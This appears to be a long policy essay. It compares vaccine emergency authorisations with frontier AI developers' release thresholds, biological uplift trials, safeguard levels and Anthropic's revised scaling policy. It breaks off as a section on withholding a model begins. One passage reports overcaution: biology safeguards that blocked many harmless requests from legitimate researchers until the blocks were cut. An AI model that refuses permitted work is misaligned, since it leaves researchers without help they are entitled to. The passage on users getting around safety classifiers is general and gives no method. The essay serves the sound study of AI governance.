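Pfizer applied for authorization on 20 November 2020. Its trial had about 44,000 participants. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases of COVID-19 among 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 162 among 17,511 in the placebo group. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* puts efficacy at 95%, with a confidence interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. The lower bound was three times the required 30%.

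The evidence on severe disease was thinner. At least seven days after the second dose, there was one severe case in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group, giving an estimated efficacy of 75% with an interval from well below zero to 99.5%. After the first dose, the counts were one and nine, giving an efficacy of 88.9% with an interval from 20.1% to 99.7%. This second result met the FDA's expectation of five severe cases in the placebo group and made it unlikely that the vaccine worsened the disease, but the estimate of protection was still imprecise.

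The trial met the two-month median follow-up among the 37,586 participants in the main safety analysis, all enrolled by 9 October, but not among everyone enrolled, because Pfizer had added adolescents and people with HIV later. The FDA judged that the two groups together gave a comprehensive picture of safety. That was reasonable, since adding later recruits did not weaken the evidence from earlier ones, but the FDA could not have reached that conclusion from the median alone.

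Serious adverse events were about equally common in both groups. Four vaccine recipients and nobody on placebo developed Bell's palsy, a temporary weakness of the face. If the vaccine had no effect on the risk, all four cases would fall in the vaccine group by chance about one time in 16. The FDA considered four cases normal for a group that size and recommended watching for more cases after release.

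It also noted that the trial could not show whether protection lasted beyond two months, whether the vaccine prevented transmission or death, or how well it worked in children under 16 and people with weak immune systems. The FDA authorised the vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 11 December, the day after its outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines such as Pfizer's were later found to have a rare side effect, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), mainly in young men. In *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) estimated about 13 cases per million second doses in men aged 18 to 49, compared with about 3,050 hospital admissions prevented over six months. Even if all 18,801 vaccine recipients in Pfizer's safety analysis had been men of that age, the trial would probably have had no cases.

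### The Johnson & Johnson pause

In February 2021 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine. On 13 April the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use after six women developed blood clots in the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine by then, so the reported rate was below one in a million.

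Six reports were enough because blood clots rarely occur together with low platelets, and doctors in Europe had just described the same syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses similar technology. Officials could not have linked six cases of appendicitis to the vaccine, because appendicitis is common. Harm from an AI model may be harder to recognise, because fraud victims usually can't tell whether the criminal had a model's help.

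The count rose quickly once doctors knew what to look for. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases of the wider syndrome among 7.98 million doses by 21 April. Three patients had died. Thirteen of the 15 were women aged 18 to 49, among whom the rate was 7 per million doses. A man in the company's trial had also developed the syndrome, but a single case could not establish that the vaccine was the cause. At the rate eventually measured, a trial would have needed about 780,000 vaccine recipients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

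CDC's advisers compared the risk with the COVID-19 that vaccination would prevent over one month:

| Per million doses | Deaths prevented | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 6 | 56 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 394 | 661 | 1 |
| Men aged 18–49 | 6 | 51 | 1 |
| Men aged 50 and over | 471 | 760 | 0 |

The case for the vaccine was overwhelming for older people but much closer for younger women. If a fifth of the clotting cases were fatal, as among the first 15, a million doses in this group would cause between one and two deaths and prevent six. The table understates the benefit because it counts only one month of protection. But it also compares the vaccine with no vaccine, and a woman who could get an mRNA vaccine the following week had a better alternative.

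On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. Restricting the vaccine by age or sex would have avoided most of the clots, but health departments relied on its single dose to vaccinate people who were hard to reach twice, such as those who were homeless or housebound.

In the advisers' model, MacNeil and colleagues assumed that vaccination would resume at half the earlier pace and reach 9.8 million people in six months. That implies an earlier pace of about 108,000 people a day, so the ten-day pause postponed about 1.1 million vaccinations. If none of those people had received any vaccine for the next six months, a rough estimate from the model is that 65 to 160 more people would have died of COVID-19 and about three clotting cases would have been avoided. Most people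 presumably had another vaccine or waited, so the number of additional deaths was probably much lower.

On that count alone, the pause looks like a poor trade. Its main value was information. Officials found more cases, identified who seemed most at risk, and told doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, the usual drug, because the syndrome resembles a known reaction to it. This advice may have helped less than they hoped. Of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause, 5 died (13%), compared with 3 of the 15 vaccinated afterwards (20%). The numbers are too small to show that treatment got worse, but there is no sign that it improved, and Oliver and colleagues suggest that severe clots progressed too fast.

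By the end of August 2021 there had been 54 cases and 8 deaths among 14.1 million doses. The first reports had also been misleading about who was at risk. In April nobody had reported a case in a man since the vaccine's release, but men made up 17 of the 54 patients by the end of August.

The reported rate of clotting doubled between April and August 2021, from about 1.9 to 3.8 cases per million doses. In December the advisers voted 15 to 0 to recommend mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine was still better than no vaccine, but the United States now had plenty of safer and more effective ones. In May 2022 the FDA restricted it to adults who could not have another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. Clots were still rare, so the decision also depended heavily on the supply of alternatives. Releasing an AI model could likewise be justified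 while it is the only one that can do something useful, and stop being justified once a safer model can do the same.

### RotaShield at home and abroad

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, who can die of dehydration. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 on placebo. If the vaccine had no effect on the risk of intussusception, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly 40% of the time. The FDA had intussusception listed on the label as a possible side effect.

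In July 1999, after 15 reports of intussusception, CDC recommended suspending use of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Most later estimates of the risk were around 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, although some were about twice as high.

The table shows the consequences in two imaginary countries. The first roughly resembles the United States, where rotavirus killed between 20 and 60 children a year out of about 4 million births. The second resembles the poorest countries at the time. The vaccine is assumed to be less effective there, as oral vaccines often are, and fewer children with a blocked bowel reach a surgeon.

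| Per million vaccinated infants | Few rotavirus deaths | Many rotavirus deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus without the vaccine | 10 | 4,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 8 (80% efficacy) | 2,000 (50% efficacy) |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | 1 (1% fatal) | 25 (25% fatal) |
| Net lives saved | 7 | 1,975 |

The vaccine saves lives in both countries, but in the first the margin is so small that modest errors in the estimates could erase it. If the risk of obstruction were twice as high and 4% of cases were fatal, the vaccine would kill as many infants as it saved. In 1999, American officials did not know what the final estimates would be, and the country's hospitals could treat nearly every child with dehydration. RotaShield would still have prevented thousands of hospital stays per million infants, so the withdrawal also reflected a reluctance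 to injure healthy babies and a fear that parents would lose confidence in other vaccines.

In the second country, the vaccine would save 1,900 lives per million infants even if every obstruction were fatal. The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *BMJ* in 2000 that the benefits might therefore outweigh the risks for children in developing countries. But the manufacturer had stopped making RotaShield, and health officials in poorer countries were reluctant to give their children a vaccine that Americans had rejected, so in practice a decision based on American risks applied everywhere.

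The next two rotavirus vaccines came into wide use only in 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. Rotavirus was then killing roughly 450,000 children a year. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children at risk for seven years and prevented half the deaths among them, it would have saved nearly 160,000 lives.

The true loss may have been far smaller. RotaShield had little trial evidence from Africa or Asia, and somebody would have had to pay for it. WHO did not recommend even the newer vaccines for every country until 2009. The critics have a stronger argument that nobody with authority over the decision had to weigh those children's lives against the American obstructions. Researchers later found that the newer vaccines also cause intussusception, in perhaps 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 American infants, and American regulators kept them in use.

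### A polio vaccine used in stages

The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus. As *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence* explains, this virus can spread from child to child where few people are immune, and may eventually regain the ability to paralyse. Health workers had to fight the resulting outbreaks with the same kind of vaccine that had caused them, and this sometimes started new outbreaks.

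Scientists altered the virus in one oral polio vaccine, nOPV2, to make it less likely to revert to a form that causes paralysis. In November 2020, nOPV2 became the first vaccine to receive an Emergency Use Listing, WHO's counterpart to the FDA's emergency authorisation. *Safety of the novel oral poliovirus vaccine type 2 (nOPV2) in infants* describes the evidence behind the listing, which came from early trials in Belgium and Panama. Immune responses resembled those to the older vaccine, and virus shed by recipients was less likely to paralyse mice.

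These trials were too small to find rare harms, and every participant had already had some polio vaccine, whereas outbreak campaigns also vaccinate newborns who have had none. In place of data from unvaccinated newborns, WHO accepted data from infants who had received only the injected vaccine, and required a trial in unvaccinated newborns afterwards. By the time *Evaluation of the safety, immunogenicity, and faecal shedding of novel oral polio* reported that trial, countries had distributed more than 450 million doses. The results were reassuring, but if the trial had found a problem, many newborns would already have received the vaccine.

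WHO's immunisation advisers limited the first uses to countries that met certain conditions. According to *Enabling accelerated vaccine roll-out for Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, a country had to:

- have detected the type of poliovirus that nOPV2 protects against;
- be able to obtain the vaccine and deliver it quickly;
- be able to respond to an unexpected side effect without damaging its other vaccination programmes;
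- have enough surveillance to track the vaccine's safety, its genetic stability and the spread of disease.

These conditions concern the place where people will use the vaccine as much as the vaccine itself. *Deployment of novel oral polio vaccine type 2 under emergency use listing* reports that Nigeria began preparing in December 2020 and had to document 25 readiness criteria. An international team approved its plans in February 2021, and vaccination started in March. An AI developer could apply the same idea by giving early access only to customers who can detect misuse, report it and shut the model off.

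Outbreaks mostly struck places with weak health systems, which were the least able to meet the conditions. Planners expected the initial period to last only about six months. In October 2021 the advisers reviewed the first results and endorsed wider use with fewer conditions. *Safety of nOPV2 administered during a supplementary immunisation activity in Uganda, 2022* reports that WHO's vaccine safety committee still wanted fuller data before ordinary approval. According to *Novel Oral Polio Vaccine Type 2 Use for Polio Outbreak Response*, countries used close to a billion doses within three years, and WHO gave the vaccine full prequalification, its standard endorsement, in December 2023.

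The new vaccine, nOPV2, started some outbreaks. Laboratories found the first in 2023, in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By August 2024 countries had given about 1.2 billion doses, and investigators had traced 18 new outbreaks in Africa to the vaccine. Researchers estimated that the older vaccine would have caused about 76 in the same campaigns. Recent doses may yet add to the total, since the virus can spread for months before anyone detects it.

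nOPV2 caused roughly one outbreak per 66 million doses, so a cautious first stage would probably have missed these outbreaks. Six months also left little time for the virus to change, spread and be detected by a laboratory. Early monitoring could reveal common side effects and check the virus's genetic stability, but confirming that nOPV2 started fewer outbreaks than the older vaccine took hundreds of millions of doses. WHO could justify proceeding because the alternatives were the older vaccine, which was already known to cause outbreaks, or no vaccine while polio spread.

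### Proof and public trust

Critics object that emergency authorization makes the remaining evidence harder to collect. Once a vaccine is available, people in the placebo group want it. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that vaccinating them makes a long-term blinded comparison impossible. The FDA replied that authorization alone was no reason to end a trial, and asked companies to keep placebo groups for as long as feasible. But it could not stop participants from leaving, and Pfizer planned to offer the vaccine to the whole placebo group six months after their second injection. Later evidence on how long protection lasted therefore came largely from comparing people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not.

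A provisional threshold can also be lowered. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* described the 50% figure as an apparent precedent, but the FDA later dropped it and asked companies to justify their own targets. The change had some justification, because once effective vaccines exist, a new one may have to be tested against them rather than against a placebo. However, company-specific targets are harder for outsiders to check than a single published number.

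Marks said his greatest fear was that a third to a half of Americans were hesitant about a COVID-19 vaccine. The timing of the FDA's stricter guidance made trust more fragile, because the guidance made authorization before the November presidential election unlikely. Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) cites reports that the White House had blocked it. GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) reports that two administration officials denied this and described an ordinary review. The FDA published the guidance on 6 October, and Krause and Gruber warned that cutting short the two months of follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization.

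The regulators mainly replied that openness would protect trust. They published the standard for authorization before any company had results to submit, had outside advisers question the evidence in public, and made each authorization depend on further monitoring. Fink (2020) told those advisers in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines* that the FDA could revise or revoke an authorization if new safety data changed the balance of benefits and risks. The Pfizer vaccine received a full licence in August 2021, when longer follow-up was available.

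The Johnson & Johnson pause tested that reply, with mixed results. Willingness to take that vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% on 19 April. In one poll, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to get some COVID-19 vaccine than a month earlier. In a survey by the pharmacy chain CVS, about half of unvaccinated respondents said they were less likely to get any. Neither poll could measure how people would have reacted if officials had kept vaccinating and the public had learned of the clots from someone else.

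## Developers' own thresholds and their first test, Claude Opus 4

AI developers set their own release thresholds, whereas a regulator set the one for vaccine makers in 2020. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, covers twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks. Anthropic's policy faced an early test in May 2025, when the company had finished Claude Opus 4 but could not show that the model was too weak to help someone make a biological weapon.

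### Two judgements before a release

Under most of these policies, a developer first tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The policies don't require these extra safeguards for a model below the threshold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model below every threshold automatically counts as an acceptable risk. If a developer wrongly places a model below the threshold, the mistake is hard to correct because the developer never goes on to judge the remaining risk.

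The three best-known policies have similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at a model that could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to result in additional harm on a severe scale.

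None of the companies explains how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 doubles it, but adds very little to the risk from any one attempt. Whether that passes the threshold depends on how the reader interprets the definition and how many novices they expect to try.

### Three wordings of "sufficient"

The second step is vaguer still. The table compares the latest published versions.

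| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | A "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An increase in the likelihood of harm "reduced to an acceptable level" |
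| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| If a rival's model is less protected | May argue that its own model adds little risk, but needs board approval if the argument is central | May lower its requirements, but must stay more protective than the rival | May count the added risk as low |

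Anthropic's wording comes from its recommendations for the whole industry. For its own models, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections. It expects these to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no accompanying probability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objected that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

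Google DeepMind lists factors its reviewers may consider, including how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse. It does not explain how to weigh these factors, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. frontierrisk writes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

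All three companies specify who decides, but not how much risk they accept or how sure they must be. Two executives could both follow the same policy while one reads "acceptable" as a 1 in 100 chance that a determined group gets past the safeguards and the other reads it as 1 in 100,000.

A serious argument for leaving the wording loose is that a precise rule based on a poor understanding can force a developer to spend effort on the wrong protections. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It later gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it had found them too rigid.

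But a developer can also adjust a loose standard to fit whatever model it has built. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are test results that warn that a model is approaching a capability threshold. If a model sets off an alert and the company judges that the capability threshold is still distant, it may move the alert threshold. That could be a correction of an oversensitive test or the lowering of aspirations that Herbert Simon described. Outsiders would need the test results and the company's reasoning to tell which.

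### A grading of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52%.

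Almost no company stated a numerical limit on risk, said what capability would make it pause development, or looked systematically for dangers it had not foreseen. Koessler and colleagues had pointed out the lack of numerical limits a year earlier.

The grades are for documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its policy, or score badly while behaving carefully. The criteria also reflect the graders' view that methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power suit AI, which some developers dispute. The 52% figure is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because reaching it would require only commitments that at least one AI company had already made.

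### What changed in late 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced version 2 by mid-November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection and the use of safety cases. The company still judges for itself whether the layers together are sufficient.

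Anthropic spent much of 2026 adjusting a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold.

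In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold would be met only if progress accelerated, not if AI tools were merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain.

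Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. They are still difficult to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3, and argues that Anthropic therefore could not confidently deny such an effect for Mythos 5.2. METR's estimate was for a stronger internal model, and faster research may not mean equally faster progress. But 1.9 is so close to the threshold of a doubling that small choices of method decide whether the threshold is met.

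Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer for a risk report that covers a model past this threshold if the public version omits important information. Mythos 5.2 did not trigger this requirement because Anthropic judged that it fell short of the threshold.

### Rivals and marginal risk

If anyone can download an unprotected model that gives good advice on making a weapon, releasing a second model of equal ability adds very little risk. Google DeepMind gives nearly the same example in its framework and writes that some safeguards have much less value to society unless every relevant company adopts them.

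Holding back might even increase the danger. If a careful developer leaves the market, its customers move to less careful competitors, which gain money and influence over how the technology develops.

The three companies attach different conditions to the argument. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical capability system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the company needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to represent its public mission. Google DeepMind treats rival models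 as one consideration among several, with no special announcement.

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly. The clause's reasoning also has a problem, because a second model gives an attacker a second chance. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous groups and a new model's stop 60%. If the safeguards fail independently and every group tries both models, only 30% are stopped by both. The share that gets through rises from 50% to 70%, even though the new model has stronger safeguards than the rival's.

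The added risk is close to zero only when the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to obtain, and has almost no safeguards. A developer would need to know a lot about the rival's system to establish this. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should exclude the case above, as long as the company calculates the risk and doesn't just compare the two sets of safeguards.

The larger objection is that the baseline rises with each release, so small increases accumulate. The capability thresholds partly avoid this because their baselines are fixed. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. The companies let the baseline move only at the second step, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

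Better safeguards at one developer also do less to raise standards at the others. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay a release until it has. A fixed baseline at both steps would prevent the ratchet, but developers would sometimes have to withhold a model whose dangerous abilities are already freely available. Publishing both the total risk and the added risk would at least make the drift visible. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

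### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it clearly leads every competitor in highly capable models but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other circumstances, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

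Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast development moves, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic added that test results had become ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests but there was no proof that they were dangerous in practice. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company thought it could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone.

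Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise. A promise that lapses when rivals catch up also gives the least protection when competition is closest, which is when a developer has the most reason to cut corners on safety.

GovAI, a research centre, reluctantly takes the opposite view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report.

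The old commitment was also weaker than it sounded, because it didn't define "acceptable" and a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Outsiders lost a simple promise whose breach they might have noticed, but the company took on a duty to publish its reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account by Tech Trenches, the company announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already disclosed the delay to investors in October. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. This is a fair complaint about verification, but it also applied to the old commitment.

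### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" standard

When Anthropic finished Claude Opus 4, its older policy was still in force, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released its earlier models under ASL-2, but a model that passed the first biological threshold needed ASL-3.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If it could not, it had to apply the higher level as though the model had passed the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous. Missing evidence therefore counted against the model, whereas the famine committee declined to classify North Gaza for lack of evidence.

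Some of the most direct evidence came from an uplift trial that Anthropic described in the Claude Opus 4 system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Outside graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

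The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift, which is each group's average divided by the control group's, was about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 would add significant risk.

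Opus 4 nominally passed, since 2.5 is below 2.8. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the trial's small size supports that decision. The system card gives each average as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that figure describes the spread between individuals in groups of about nine, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it describes the uncertainty of the average, the interval is wider. Either way, the trial could not show that the true uplift was below 2.8.

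No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans from everyone else would have given an uplift of only 4. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If that group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of almost 2.9.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a provisional precaution. It could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold, though it had not determined that the model had done so. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. The main safeguards were tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous biological or chemical content. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

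Applying the safeguards was a reasonable response to limited evidence. They required some extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate biologists, but they might prevent a catastrophe if the model was dangerous. Because that harm would be so much greater than the inconvenience, a modest probability of danger is enough to justify the safeguards, even when it would not justify withholding the model.

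Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is plausible, but the company changed the standard just before it had to meet it, without needing any outside body's approval.

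The case did not test whether Anthropic would delay a finished model, because the new safeguards were ready in time, but it did set an example. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise released ChatGPT agent with stronger safeguards, treating it as High in biological capability without definite evidence that it had reached that level.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Even with a good plan for a weapon, someone has to carry it out, and laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing why an experiment has failed. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing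 a virus from its genetic material.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

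The result is evidence against the idea that models of that period made novices competent in the laboratory, but it does not show that they gave no help. Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, and the trial could not rule out an uplift as large as the one in Anthropic's study.

The two trials measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Models may be much better at improving a written plan than at helping a beginner carry one out. If so, Anthropic's trial overstated the danger from novices, and Anthropic was more cautious than the risk required. However, Hong and colleagues did not test people who have laboratory skills but lack a plan, and models might help such people more than they helped the novices.

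Models have changed a good deal since the summer of 2025, so the trial cannot set an upper limit on what newer ones can do. Its findings about people stay useful longer, because only about one novice in fifteen finished the sequence with the internet alone, which gives later researchers some idea of how hard the work is without AI. The trial also shows that a high score on written questions may not translate into success in the lab, and that caution applies to any model until someone repeats the experiment.

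To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a repeat of the trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. Their results appeared about six months after the work ended, and companies had released newer models by then. When Anthropic explained version 3.0, it also complained that laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish. Researchers could partly address this by keeping a trial running and adding a group for each new model, as Ebola researchers planned to do with vaccines.

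### The same question in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 models have passed the threshold that the company could not rule out Opus 4 having reached. Anthropic now releases two versions of its most capable model: Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong biological and cyber safeguards, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for approved organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two biological thresholds. The model has reached the first, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the second, CB-2, whose definition was revised in May 2026. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without the model, the team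 would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In 2025, the company responded to uncertainty about a threshold by acting as though the model had crossed it, but in 2026 it could be uncertain and still proceed as though the model had not. Some uncertainty is unavoidable, and a rule that treated every model as past every threshold would be useless. But "probably below" is an easier standard to meet than "sufficiently far below", so the change gives the developer the benefit of the doubt.

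In November, Anthropic asked teams to work with Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders quoted by thezvi estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In that scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

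These results seem to support Anthropic's decision, because a model that saves three weeks of reading and calculation but produces unworkable designs has not replaced a leading specialist. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic never stated what score would have put it above. The 2025 trial had cut-offs of 2.8 and 5, so outsiders could see how close Opus 4 came and question the arithmetic. They cannot do the same with Mythos 5.2's results of 15 working days and 3 out of 10.

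Anthropic has also changed its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The model still refused dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the company was right that most of the blocked requests were harmless, the blocks had hindered legitimate researchers more than one would infer from the number of refusals per million conversations.

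Crossing CB-2 would not by itself oblige Anthropic to withhold a model. Anthropic plans instead to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of biological uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter and would require safeguards that even a well-funded team is unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic has not committed to following them unilaterally.

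## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: limited release, withdrawal and return

In its biological tests, Anthropic had to guess how often a better-written plan would lead to a real attack. Cybersecurity tests require less guesswork, because a model that can break into a program during a test can break into the same program elsewhere. In April 2026 the company withheld a model because of its ability to break into software. In June it released a successor with safeguards but had to switch it off three days later.

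### Withholding Mythos Preview

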